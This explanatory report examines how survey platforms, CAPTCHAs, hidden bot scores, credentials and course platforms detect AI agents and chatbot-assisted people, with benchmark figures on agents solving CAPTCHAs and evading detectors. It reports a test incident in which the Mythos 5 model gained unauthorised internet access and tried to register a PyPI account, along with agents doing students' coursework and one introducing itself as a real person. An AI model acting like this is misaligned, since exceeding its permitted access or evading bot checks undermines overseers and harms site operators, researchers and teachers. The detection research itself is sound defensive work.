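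| Platform | Respondents | Failed typing test | Failed any of five | Prevalence if all agents are caught | Prevalence if 80% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 15.3% |
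| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% | 22.2% |
| MTurk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 49.7% |

These figures are imprecise because the samples were only about 200 each. Given sampling error alone, the true rate behind the first Prolific estimate could be anywhere from zero to roughly 8%.

The false-positive rate matters even more on a platform where few responses involve AI. Zhang and colleagues measured it while research assistants were in the room, and they note that people at home may look up answers or paste text. If 4% of honest people online fail a test, the Prolific estimate falls to 2.1%, and if 6% do, it falls to zero. The MTurk estimate hardly changes and is still 37% at a false-positive rate of 6%.

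#### Agents that the tests never catch

The detection rate in the formula has to be the average for the agents actually on the platform, but nobody knows that average. Researchers instead use the rate for agents they chose themselves, and this choice matters a lot. Wang and colleagues found that the same text detectors did well on one kind of AI use but little better than guessing on another.

The corrected estimate leaves out agents that pass every test. Suppose 1,000 responses include 37 from agents that the tests always catch. The tests flag those 37 and about 23 of the 963 people, which gives the 6.0% flag rate seen on Prolific. If 200 of the people were instead agents that the tests never catch, the tests would still flag the original 37 agents but only about 18 of the remaining 763 people, and the flag rate would drop to 5.5%. The corrected estimate would drop from 3.7% to 3.2%, even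 though the true share of agents would have risen from 3.7% to 23.7%.

Zhang and colleagues think that such agents are rare. Independent experts built six agents for them without knowing the tests, and the tests caught all six. The only agent that escaped was designed by someone who knew the tests fully, and it cost about six times what the survey paid. The team also examined how the cleaner platforms enrol people and concluded that the procedures seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. Tchernichovski and Jacoby are less reassured, because the cost of running agents has been falling quickly. This evidence concerns what a cheat would find worthwhile, so it makes a large hidden population of agents on Prolific unlikely for now but cannot replace a count.

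#### What the flagged responses did to a result

Zhang and colleagues ended their survey by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who had failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who had passed gave 1.04. The MTurk average was 2.33, far above the 0.86 among people tested in person. After the team removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average.

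So contamination can change a finding substantially, and screening can reverse most of that change. But this question was unusually sensitive to contamination, because a person who had just used a chatbot to answer the survey would be inclined to call the practice acceptable.

### Counting people who use a chatbot

Several teams have set out to count AI-assisted people, mostly by watching the keyboard.

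Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones in July and August 2025. They suspected a participant of using AI if that person copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of MTurk participants met at least one of these criteria. None of the participants used an agent that operates a browser, as such agents were not yet widely available.

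The 8% figure represents four people out of 50. A longer version of the survey on Prolific produced one suspect in 50, and a version that asked people not to use AI produced none, so the three samples together give 5 in 150, or 3.3%. The MTurk figure is too large to be due to chance, but it may reflect more than AI use. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests they were working together. The investigation described by the Association for Psychological Science found people buying and selling MTurk worker numbers on Facebook.

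Only 67.4% of the respondents suspected of using AI answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. All three commercial models that Xu and Malkin tried got it right, so many of the suspected respondents were probably pasting AI text into the open questions and clicking through the rest at random.

Pasting by itself is a poor sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, 30.7% of respondents copied or pasted something at least once, excluding the group for whom the researchers had disabled this. The 45% that Rilla and colleagues saw in a pilot study on Prolific is a similarly broad count, so it is better read as an upper limit on AI use.

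*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher et al., 2026) reports three Prolific studies that recorded the keystrokes of 928 participants between May and July 2025. Software flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of the answer. The researchers then compared each flagged answer with the recorded keystrokes by hand to decide whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted text they apparently had not typed, despite measures to deter this.

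Keystrokes cannot show where the text came from, so Asher and colleagues describe the 9% as consistent with AI assistance "or other forms of outsourced responding". The flagged participants were more than twice as likely as the rest to share a location with another participant, possibly because some used the same relay service to hide their locations.

### Chat histories linked to survey records

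All of these methods infer AI use from traces in the survey. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) instead used chat histories donated by 408 people on Prolific who used ChatGPT at least weekly. These people also uploaded their Prolific records, which list when each task began and ended. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

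The team found ChatGPT messages sent while a survey task was open in 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%. A language model read the messages and judged that ChatGPT had supplied or materially shaped an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%. The lead author coded 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. Even if the model missed some cases, the share of submissions with ChatGPT assistance during the task could not have exceeded 1.76%.

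The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. AI use showed no detectable rise over more than three years, which is surprising given how much ChatGPT improved in that time.

#### Ever using AI and using it often

Sehgal and colleagues also found that 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a submission at least once. This is compatible with the 1% figure because the average participant had made about 1,750 submissions, so someone who used ChatGPT on only one of them would be included in the 68% but add almost nothing to the 1%.

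Headlines often report the first kind of figure. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. That does not mean a third of answers came from AI.

People may also under-report their AI use. Sehgal and colleagues asked a separate group on Prolific whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. Others took part in a list experiment, which hides individual answers by having people report only how many statements on a list are true for them. Only some people's lists included the statement about using AI, and the difference in average counts between the two groups gave an estimate of 14.2%, not significantly higher than the direct question.

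Both figures look too low. About 63% of the surveyed group used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those users had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, the figure for the whole group would be at least 43%. Some respondents may have forgotten, or may not count a quick question to a chatbot as help. The donors may also have been heavier users than other weekly users. In any case, self-reports are a weak basis for an estimate. In the study by Xu and Malkin, nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI, including the people whose pasting had revealed it.

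#### Researchers paid for nearly everything

On Prolific, the last screen is the researcher's decision to approve or reject each submission for payment. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 of the assisted cases with a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues could confirm from the chat that the study had forbidden AI, and researchers approved all 60.

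As a test for AI, payment approval has a detection rate of 0.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The denominator of the correction is therefore close to zero, and a researcher can learn nothing about AI use from a low rejection rate. The 60 cases add little statistical evidence, because even at the ordinary rate we would expect no rejections in so small a group. They do show that a ban has little effect when breaking it carries no penalty.

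Part of the reason may be that the available tools cover only some types of question. Prolific's detector for AI-assisted people checks only open questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or another fixed type of answer.

#### Who is missing from the histories

Three-quarters of the 408 people also used other AI services, and the researchers did not see those conversations, so 1% is an underestimate for this group. But everyone in the group was a weekly ChatGPT user, and such users presumably use it on surveys more than other people do.

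Selection bias is harder to judge. Of 2,884 people who qualified for the original study, only 767 completed it and donated a chat history, and people who routinely break the rules have a reason not to donate. Sehgal and colleagues found that donors who later shared their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as donors who did not. This suggests that the later request for records added little bias, but it doesn't show whether the original request for chat histories did.

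### What explains the gap

| Study | What the researchers counted | Sample | Result | Link to a survey company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five AI tests | 893 on seven platforms | 6.0% on Prolific, up to 41.0% on MTurk | None stated |
| Gordon and colleagues | Respondents whose survey software appeared to control | 5,200 on 10 platforms | 11–16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere | Prolific funded it; two employees and a past adviser among the authors |
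| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions that ChatGPT helped to answer | 712,930 submissions by 408 people on Prolific | 1.0% | Authors declare none |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents with suspicious pasting or an admission | 250 on two platforms | 8% on Prolific, 83.7% on MTurk | None stated |
| Asher and colleagues | Respondents who had not typed their text | 928 on Prolific | About 9% | None stated |

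The two estimates of agents on Prolific are closer than they first appear. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 3 of the 200 respondents (1.5%) failed the typing test, and that sample is too small to distinguish 1.5% from 1%. Most of the other failures came from tests that a few honest people also fail. The typing test may also have caught people who pasted from a chatbot, whom Prolific's detector would rightly pass because it looks for automated software. Few responses on Prolific therefore appear to come from the kinds of agents that researchers can detect.

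How many people use AI to help them answer depends heavily on the type of study. Xu and Malkin, as well as Asher and colleagues, ran studies with open-ended questions, where a chatbot saves the most effort. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy paid tasks. The 1% figure is an average across more than 127,000 studies of all kinds.

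That probably does not account for the whole difference between 9% and 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found help with free-form answers in 57.5% of the assisted submissions, or about 0.6% of all submissions. If the true rate in studies with open questions were 9%, such studies could account for only about 6% of submissions on Prolific, and they are surely more common than that. Other chatbots, answers outsourced to another person and heavy users' reluctance to donate their histories could each explain part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

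The gap between the estimates affects how many participants a study needs. Asher and colleagues estimate that cheating at the level they saw shrinks a measured effect by about 10%. Since the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, that alone means a study needs about 23% more participants, and in their simulations the increase was up to 30%. If the loss is proportional to the share of assisted responses, assistance in 1% of responses would shrink the effect by only about 1%, which would be hard to notice in most studies.

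The estimates are harder to reconcile for platforms other than Prolific. On Clickworker and the Qualtrics panel, about one respondent in ten failed a typing test that all 211 people tested in person passed, yet Gordon and colleagues found almost no agents on any platform except MTurk. The typing test may have caught people pasting from chatbots, or Prolific's detector may miss some agents. Running both detectors on the same respondents would help distinguish these explanations, but Prolific would first have to let outside researchers use its detector on other companies' panels.

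## CAPTCHAs and automated bot detection

Zhang and colleagues took one of their five tests, reCAPTCHA, from the web. Google supplies it to websites to stop programs from opening accounts, posting spam or buying up concert tickets. It is the best-known CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart). The older CAPTCHA design requires visitors to solve a puzzle. The newer one estimates in the background whether a visitor is a person, usually without requiring them to do anything.

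### Puzzles and hidden scores

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the puzzle was meant to be easy for a person and expensive to automate. Someone opening one account barely notices ten seconds of work, but at that rate the puzzles for 100,000 accounts would take a person about 278 hours. The CAPTCHA service receives the visitor's answer, sometimes with a record of clicks and drags, and tells the website whether the visitor passed. The site owner can count the visitors who passed but cannot see which of them were people.

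A CAPTCHA has to stop the best software and still let nearly every person through. 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, compares this to designing a bear-proof rubbish bin. It cites a 2023 study in which people solved various puzzles 50% to 85% of the time, while published attack programs had solved the same types 85% to 100% of the time. Those programs needed training on each type of puzzle, whereas an AI agent can attempt a puzzle it has never seen by reading the instructions.

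Puzzles also drive customers away. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason CAPTCHA companies have moved towards hidden scores.

A hidden score can draw on evidence about a visitor's device, network and behaviour. Device evidence includes the browser, its settings and any sign that software is controlling it. Network evidence includes the visitor's internet address, which may belong to a home or a data centre. Behavioural evidence includes mouse movements, typing rhythm and reaction times. According to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha use behaviour as well as device signals, while Cloudflare's Turnstile relies mainly on the device and network.

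reCAPTCHA v3 condenses its evidence into a number between 0 and 1 for each session, with higher numbers for visitors who seem human. The site owner sets a threshold, which is 0.5 by default, and decides what happens to visitors below it. The site may block them or ask for further proof of identity. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would stop more programs but also more people, and the owner has no list of who was really a person to show which effect was larger.

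CAPTCHAs now usually rely on hidden scores. Ousat and colleagues searched 350,174 home pages of heavily visited websites for four major CAPTCHA services and found at least one on 35,786 of them. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of these sites, the older reCAPTCHA v2 for 25%, Turnstile for 5% and hCaptcha for 3%. The search missed CAPTCHAs that appear only on inner pages such as sign-up forms, so the true number is higher. Many services also show a puzzle in doubtful cases. Wikipedia switched to hCaptcha in 2026, and 爱范儿 reports that only about one user in a thousand now sees a visual puzzle there.

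### How well agents solve the puzzles

Several teams have tested agents on visible puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 225 puzzles of 20 modern types. Roundtable, a company that sells a rival detection product, had agents attempt reCAPTCHA v2 for its *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. reCAPTCHA v2 asks visitors to pick out objects such as traffic lights in a grid of images. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced 27 new types of puzzle, and *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types. A dash in the table means the main results include no human pass rate.

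| Date | Study | Puzzles | People | Best agent | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Luo and colleagues | 20 modern types | 93.3% | 40.0% | OpenAI o3 |
| Late 2025 | Roundtable | reCAPTCHA v2, up to five tries | – | 60% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| February 2026 | Liu and colleagues | 27 new types | 98.8% | 5.9% | GPT-5.2 |
| June 2026 | Song and colleagues | Ten types, plain version | – | 90.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
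| June 2026 | Song and colleagues | Five types, hard version | – | 62.0% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| June 2026 | Song and colleagues | Eight types, way of solving also checked | – | 45.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The best score went from 40% to 60% to 6% to 90% in about a year, mostly because the puzzles changed. Progress is easier to see when the puzzles stay the same. Liu and colleagues, who include several members of the Open CaptchaWorld team, tested newer models on older types of puzzle. Leading models always solved the type that asks for a particular animal. They also solved 80% to 90% of the "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row. Once an agent has read the grid correctly, it can quickly check the possible swaps before clicking.

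#### Puzzles designed around the weaknesses of agents

Liu and colleagues based their new puzzles on things that people do without much thought, such as counting holes, judging which layer is at the back or recognising a shape that appears only when it moves. They generated trial puzzles of each type and gave them to Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model. They kept a type only if the model solved fewer than 30% of the trial puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a sample.

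This selection made a low score almost certain for Gemini 3 Flash, which got 3.2%. The other five models were not used in the selection, yet they scored between 0.9% and 5.9%, so they seem to share many of the same weaknesses. Raising Gemini 3 Flash from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest improved its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. Agents often looked at the right part of the page and then did the wrong thing. On one puzzle that required dragging a piece into place, the agent pressed "Submit" without dragging anything.

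GPT-5.2 had the best score, 5.9%, which probably represents only eight solved puzzles out of 135. Its results for individual types are all multiples of 20%, which suggests that it was given five puzzles of each type. With so small a sample, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. A low average can also hide a weak puzzle type. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.0% but solved 60% of the static jigsaws, so a website that used only jigsaws would have had little protection against it.

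Liu and colleagues argue that such attempts would be ruinously expensive for attackers. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122, or about $390 per solved puzzle if it solved eight. But Gemini 3 Flash solved about 15 puzzles for $6.50, or less than 50 cents each. Someone who wants a single account can afford that, although it would be expensive for someone who wants to post a million spam comments.

#### Repeated attempts

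Roundtable counted a trial as a success if the agent solved any of up to five challenges, although agents sometimes lost count and tried more. The success rates over 75 trials were 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5, but the rates for single challenges were much lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of the ordinary grids, 21.2% of the grids that replaced clicked pictures with new ones, and none of the grids in which the object spanned several squares.

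An agent that solves one challenge in six still gets through 60% of the time if it has five independent tries:

1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 0.60

If attempts are independent, a pass rate of 5.9% per puzzle gives about a 26% chance of passing at least one of five puzzles. A site owner therefore needs to know the pass rate per visitor, after all permitted retries, as well as the rate per puzzle.

GPT-5 did worst because it reasoned at length and kept changing its selections until the challenge timed out. A faster model of the same ability would have scored higher.

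#### Checking how the visitor solved the puzzle

Song and colleagues first accepted any correct final answer. In a stricter version, the agent's recorded clicks and drags also had to fit the task. A slider puzzle, for example, required a continuous drag. On the eight puzzle types that had both versions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Its score on sliders fell from 98.3% to 10.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell less, from 71.3% to 45.0%, and took first place.

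How a visitor reaches an answer can therefore reveal more than the answer itself. But the main results cover only agents, so they do not show how many people the stricter rule would reject. Someone who moves the pointer with a keyboard or an assistive device might also leave an unusual record.

#### The puzzles that visitors actually meet

An average over many types treats a rare puzzle as though it mattered as much as a common one. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, corrected for this by looking for CAPTCHAs on 10,000 popular websites. They found them on 2,095 and sorted them into 18 types. They then simulated a visitor who follows links at random, to estimate how often each type would appear, and used those shares as weights:

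weighted pass rate = sum over all types of (share of encounters × pass rate on that type)

Two of the 18 CAPTCHA types make up 70.7% of encounters: picking out objects in a grid of nine pictures (35.9%) and selecting the parts of one large picture that contain an object (34.8%). The six distorted-text types together make up 17.1%. An agent that could solve every distorted-text CAPTCHA but no others would score 33% on a plain average of the 18 types and 17% on an average weighted by how often each type is encountered.

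The weighting changes how to interpret the other benchmarks. Four of the eight models that Song and colleagues tested solved every plain text puzzle, but those puzzles are uncommon on the web. Challenges that require selecting parts of one large picture are much more common, and none of Roundtable's agents solved more than 1.9% of them. The best commercial model that Wu and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Roundtable also tested in late 2025, so their ranking is weak evidence about current agents.

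### GPT-6 and Mythos 5 in September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 cleared all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by the developer Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels grow increasingly absurd, and players have to find Waldo in a crowd, draw a perfect circle and park a car. In a comment on a blog post about the result, a reader with years of experience in biology said they were stuck on level four, which asks for pictures of vegetables.

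*AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes an AI agent failing a CAPTCHA, an incident from Anthropic's report on security incidents during testing. The company's Mythos 5 model had gained unauthorised access to the internet and was trying to register an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software. The CAPTCHA required it to pick the shape that did not match the others, and it went over the same images repeatedly until the challenge expired. At one point it did not realise that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

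*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) presents both stories and concludes, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." The stories are compatible, though, because they involve different models from different companies and very different tests. Players of the game can work out a level by trial and error, as another reader did with the vegetables. The PyPI challenge expired while Mythos 5 was still reasoning, much as GPT-5 had run out of time in Roundtable's test. One success and one failure also do not give a pass rate for either model.

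Liu and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, traced many failures to clicking or dragging in the wrong place. Newer models may make this mistake less often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on a screen, GPT-6 scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 5.9% from February 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-6 would do on the same puzzles.

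hCaptcha (2026) maintains that its puzzles remain effective, partly because they slow attackers down and raise their costs even when software can solve them. The company sells the puzzles, but the argument is reasonable for attacks that depend on volume. It offers less comfort in a case like PyPI, where the agent needed only one account and could have spent hours on it.

### What hidden scores catch

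Hidden scoring involves no puzzle, so its success depends on whether an agent's browser and behaviour look different from a person's. Most published comparisons come from companies with a product to sell.

Roundtable sells a detector called Proof of Human. In its earlier benchmark, it tested five detectors on 150 automated sessions each, split equally among simple scripts, tools that control a real browser, and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Proof of Human scored highest. A detector that caught every simple script and nothing else would score 33%, so the overall rate does not show whether a detector can recognise an agent.

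The Proof of Human comparison of October 2026 reported results separately for each kind of automation, with 20 runs for each combination of detector and bot. hCaptcha and Turnstile caught 95% to 100% of the scripted bots but only 0% to 16% of the agents. By contrast, reCAPTCHA v3 caught 72% to 100% of the agents but none of the disguised scripted browsers.

With only 20 runs, a detector that misses every one could still have a true detection rate as high as about 14%. But chance cannot explain the gap between 95% and 16%. The vendor has an interest in making its rivals look weak, so the good result for reCAPTCHA v3 is more believable than the bad results for the others.

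The result also contradicts Roundtable's own earlier *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*, which said that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect agents using real browsers, such as OpenAI's Operator. Google may have improved the detector since then, or the newer test may have used agents that are easier to recognise. Detection rates do differ widely between agents. In tests by Rilla and colleagues, reCAPTCHA caught some set-ups on every run and never caught others.

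A second vendor, Resemble AI, reported similar weaknesses in six detection tools, which caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents. It said its own product caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, notes that Resemble AI gave neither a sample size nor a figure for how often people were wrongly flagged. Without the second figure, the 98.8% means little, because a detector that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of agents.

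#### What the site owner would notice

Suppose a website receives 900 sign-up attempts a day from scripted bots and 100 from AI agents. Its detector catches 97% of the scripts and 8% of the agents, in line with the October results for hCaptcha and Turnstile. It blocks 881 attempts and lets 119 through. If attempts by agents rise to 900 a day, the detector blocks 945 attempts and lets 855 through.

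The number of automated accounts created on the site each day has risen sevenfold, but the owner's log shows only 7% more blocked bots than before. That increase looks like the result of a detector working well on a busier site, so the owner doesn't notice the failure until the accounts do something visible, such as posting spam.

Web traffic statistics also miss agents that pass as people. Prosopo (2026), a company that sells CAPTCHAs, cites Cloudflare data showing that automated programs made 58% of web requests in June 2026. But Fortune (2026) notes that detectors can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature, so the 58% includes only requests that were flagged. It is also not the share of visitors that are programs, because a single program can make thousands of requests.

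#### People and welcome agents who get blocked

Roundtable acknowledges as a limitation that it did not measure how often the detectors in its earlier benchmark blocked real people. People do get blocked. Cloudflare acknowledges in its troubleshooting guide that a person can get stuck in repeated checks, and that browser extensions, proxies and network conditions can interfere with the checks. In *PACT*, a post for the browser maker Mozilla, Jackson (2026) describes the registration walls, block pages and "endless CAPTCHAs" that people face when they use a private window or a VPN, which hides a user's internet address.

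A low hidden score can leave a visitor more confused than a failed puzzle would, because the page may only reload, with no explanation of why the site turned them away and no way to appeal.

Some automated visitors are also customers. Worley (2026), in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*, reports that shoppers who send AI agents to buy things increasingly trigger anti-bot systems. Google has added an agent to its Chrome browser that carries out tasks on webpages. Worley is an executive at SEON, which sells fraud prevention, and gives an opinion rather than a measurement, but the problem follows from how the screens work. A detector that gets better at recognising agents will also turn away more of these shoppers, unless the site can tell which agents to admit.

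### Credentials for people and signatures for agents

Manic (2026) argues in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that websites now have to ask separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent is allowed, two questions they used to treat as one. Different technologies address each question.

#### Anonymous credentials

A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder is a person without revealing which person. In June 2026, Cloudflare announced a related but broader system, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Its stated aim is to help "humans and bots prove that their traffic is not malicious". TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reports that the group plans to submit PACT as a web standard. PACT was not yet in use at the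 end of July.

These systems rely on an issuer, an organisation that has some reason to trust the visitor or the visitor's device. The issuer signs a token, and the visitor's browser later presents it to a website. An ordinary signature would let the issuer recognise the token and learn which websites its holder had visited. A blind signature prevents this, because the issuer signs the token without seeing it.

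A standard method works with remainders, and small numbers are enough to show the steps:

1. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret.
2. The browser chooses a token, 5, and a random number to hide it, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, takes the remainder after dividing by 33, and sends the result, 7, to the issuer.
3. The issuer raises this 7 to its secret power, which is also 7, and sends back the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 28.
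4. The browser divides 28 by its random number, 2, and gets 14. This is the issuer's signature on the token 5.
5. A website checks the signature with the published numbers. It calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 after dividing by 33, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer received 7 and returned 28, while the website receives 5 and 14. Even if the two share their records, they cannot match the token to the visitor, because a different token combined with a different random number could also have produced 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can work out the secret number.

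PACT's cryptography keeps visitors anonymous, but it does not determine who can get a token. Prosopo, a competitor of Cloudflare, says that PACT depends on trusted issuers and on browser attestation, in which a browser or device proves that it is genuine. People with an unusual browser, an old computer or no account with a suitable issuer may find it hard to get a token. If websites come to expect tokens, visitors without one will look suspicious. These may be the same people Mozilla hopes PACT will help, who already face repeated CAPTCHAs.

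Apple is also missing from the group, although it helped develop the earlier technology that PACT builds on and added a version of it to Safari about four years earlier. Apple could still join or continue with its own system. Until that is settled, a website that treats a missing PACT token as evidence against a visitor would risk losing Safari users.

When issuers make tokens harder to get, they exclude more people who run large numbers of agents, but also more honest people. Limiting the number of tokens per holder helps against large attacks, because someone who wants 100,000 accounts would need many identities. The limit does not stop a person from letting an agent use their browser and tokens for a single task.

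A PACT token can also vouch for an agent acting on a person's behalf. This suits a shop, which mainly wants to avoid abuse, but is little help to a survey researcher, who needs the person's own answers.

Other new checks require more effort from the visitor. In June 2026, Google introduced one in which people make hand gestures in front of a camera while software tracks their knuckles, and it has tested another in which they scan a code with their phone. Both rely on physical presence, which agents lack. But using a camera is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to read a page, and some people have no phone or cannot make the gestures. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own puzzles, which depend on sight, and recommend offering alternatives.

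#### Signed requests from agents

An agent can also identify itself openly. The company that runs it creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key. The website checks the signature with the published key and can then admit the agent, restrict what it does or refuse it. A scripted bot can copy the name of a well-known agent, but it cannot produce that agent's signature without the secret key. hCaptcha also wants agents to identify themselves.

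A signature shows which company runs the agent. It does not show that the customer approved a particular purchase, so a shop still needs a separate record of authorisation, such as the one the Australian payment service provides. Customers may also not want a website to know that they are using an agent or which company supplies it, and the signature reveals both.

Smaller developers may be at a disadvantage, because a website has to decide whose keys to trust, and the easiest policy is to accept only those of a few large companies. Someone who runs an open model at home could sign every request honestly and still get blocked.

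A website cannot use a missing signature to tell people from undeclared agents, because both send unsigned requests. It still has to screen this traffic with a puzzle or a hidden score.

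## Remote proctoring and unsupervised online coursework

Unlike most website owners, a university knows who should be using its online courses, because every student logs in. The login shows whose account is in use but not who is doing the work. For ordinary coursework, universities usually rely on the login and a record of activity. For exams, some add a locked-down browser, which blocks other programs and websites until the exam ends. Others also film the student through a webcam, and software or a human reviewer looks for signs of cheating.

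### Coursework behind a login

Students take quizzes, hand in essays and join class discussions on a course platform such as Blackboard or Instructure's Canvas, which is among the most popular. A teacher who suspects cheating can check the platform's records for a quiz finished impossibly fast, or several assignments handed in within minutes of each other.

If a student willingly gives an AI agent access to their account, the login works as usual. A student who copies answers from a chatbot leaves an even more ordinary record, because a person is opening the pages and clicking.

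Several educators demonstrated in 2025 that agents could do online coursework. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a test by David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. Anna Mills, a college English instructor, tried Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, on a Canvas account with no real students. Mills writes in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that it "jumped right into completing quizzes". The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat* describes a video in which ChatGPT's agent did an exercise meant to help classmates get to know each other, and introduced itself as Yun Moh, the instructional designer who made the video. *Agentic AI*, a physics instructor's presentation, reports that an agent "aced" an exam in a third-semester modern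 physics course and submitted a research paper with five references that checked out.

These were single demonstrations, so they give no pass rate. The Verge found the agents slow, and some educators saw them occasionally refuse academic work. Some American students have since gone further, handing entire online courses to agents while they use their phones or play games, according to IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *New York Times* story from 10 August.

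#### The Einstein agent

In February 2026, the company Companion released Einstein, an agent built for this purpose. Einstein would attend lectures, write papers, take tests and join discussions, according to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* Companion's founder, Advait Paliwal, was a 22-year-old who had dropped out of a master's programme at Brown University, according to an *Inside Higher Ed* article quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026).

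A journalist tried Einstein on a free introductory statistics course. It worked through eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour and finished with a perfect score, although it took one quiz 15 times. A teacher who looked only at the grades would have seen an excellent student, though the course log would have given good reason to be suspicious.

Einstein was available for only a few days. Times Higher Education's *Strange case of 'Einstein AI' spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) reports that Companion first changed its marketing from promising to finish assignments while students slept to promising to prepare flashcards overnight. The company took the tool down on 26 February. Paliwal said he had received a legal demand from CMG Worldwide, which licenses Albert Einstein's name for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

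A trademark dispute removed Einstein, but the underlying capability is still available. Watkins points out in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech* that the product was a wrapper around OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Students who use such services also take a risk, because the login they share may open their email and financial-aid accounts. A philosopher of data science told Times Higher Education that giving that login to an unknown company was "extremely dangerous".

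#### What the companies replied

Moh asked Instructure to block agents from posing as students. After nearly a month, the company's executives replied that they preferred to develop teaching methods that prevent cheating. Mills reports that Instructure marked Moh's public request "Will not consider". The company told The Verge that it could never keep agents out completely because it cannot control software on a student's own device.

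The companies that make agents mostly put the responsibility on students or described it as shared. Perplexity had run advertisements in which actors told students that Comet could do their quizzes. When a video of Comet doing online homework appeared, Perplexity's chief executive reposted it with the comment "Absolutely don't do this." A Perplexity spokesperson told The Verge that people had used every learning tool since the abacus to cheat. OpenAI's head of education spoke of a "shared responsibility" to help students use AI well. Google, however, paused a "homework help" button in its Chrome browser after teachers complained, and described the button as a test.

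Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) goes further than Instructure and argues that no web service provider can reliably detect an agent on its own, because an agent using a student's account looks like the student. This claim is too broad, since survey researchers have caught many agents by their typing, device settings and IP addresses. But some of those agents ran in a company's data centre, and an agent in a student's own browser may be harder to catch because it shares the student's device and connection. Blackboard also has an interest in the claim, which would excuse its own failure to detect agents.

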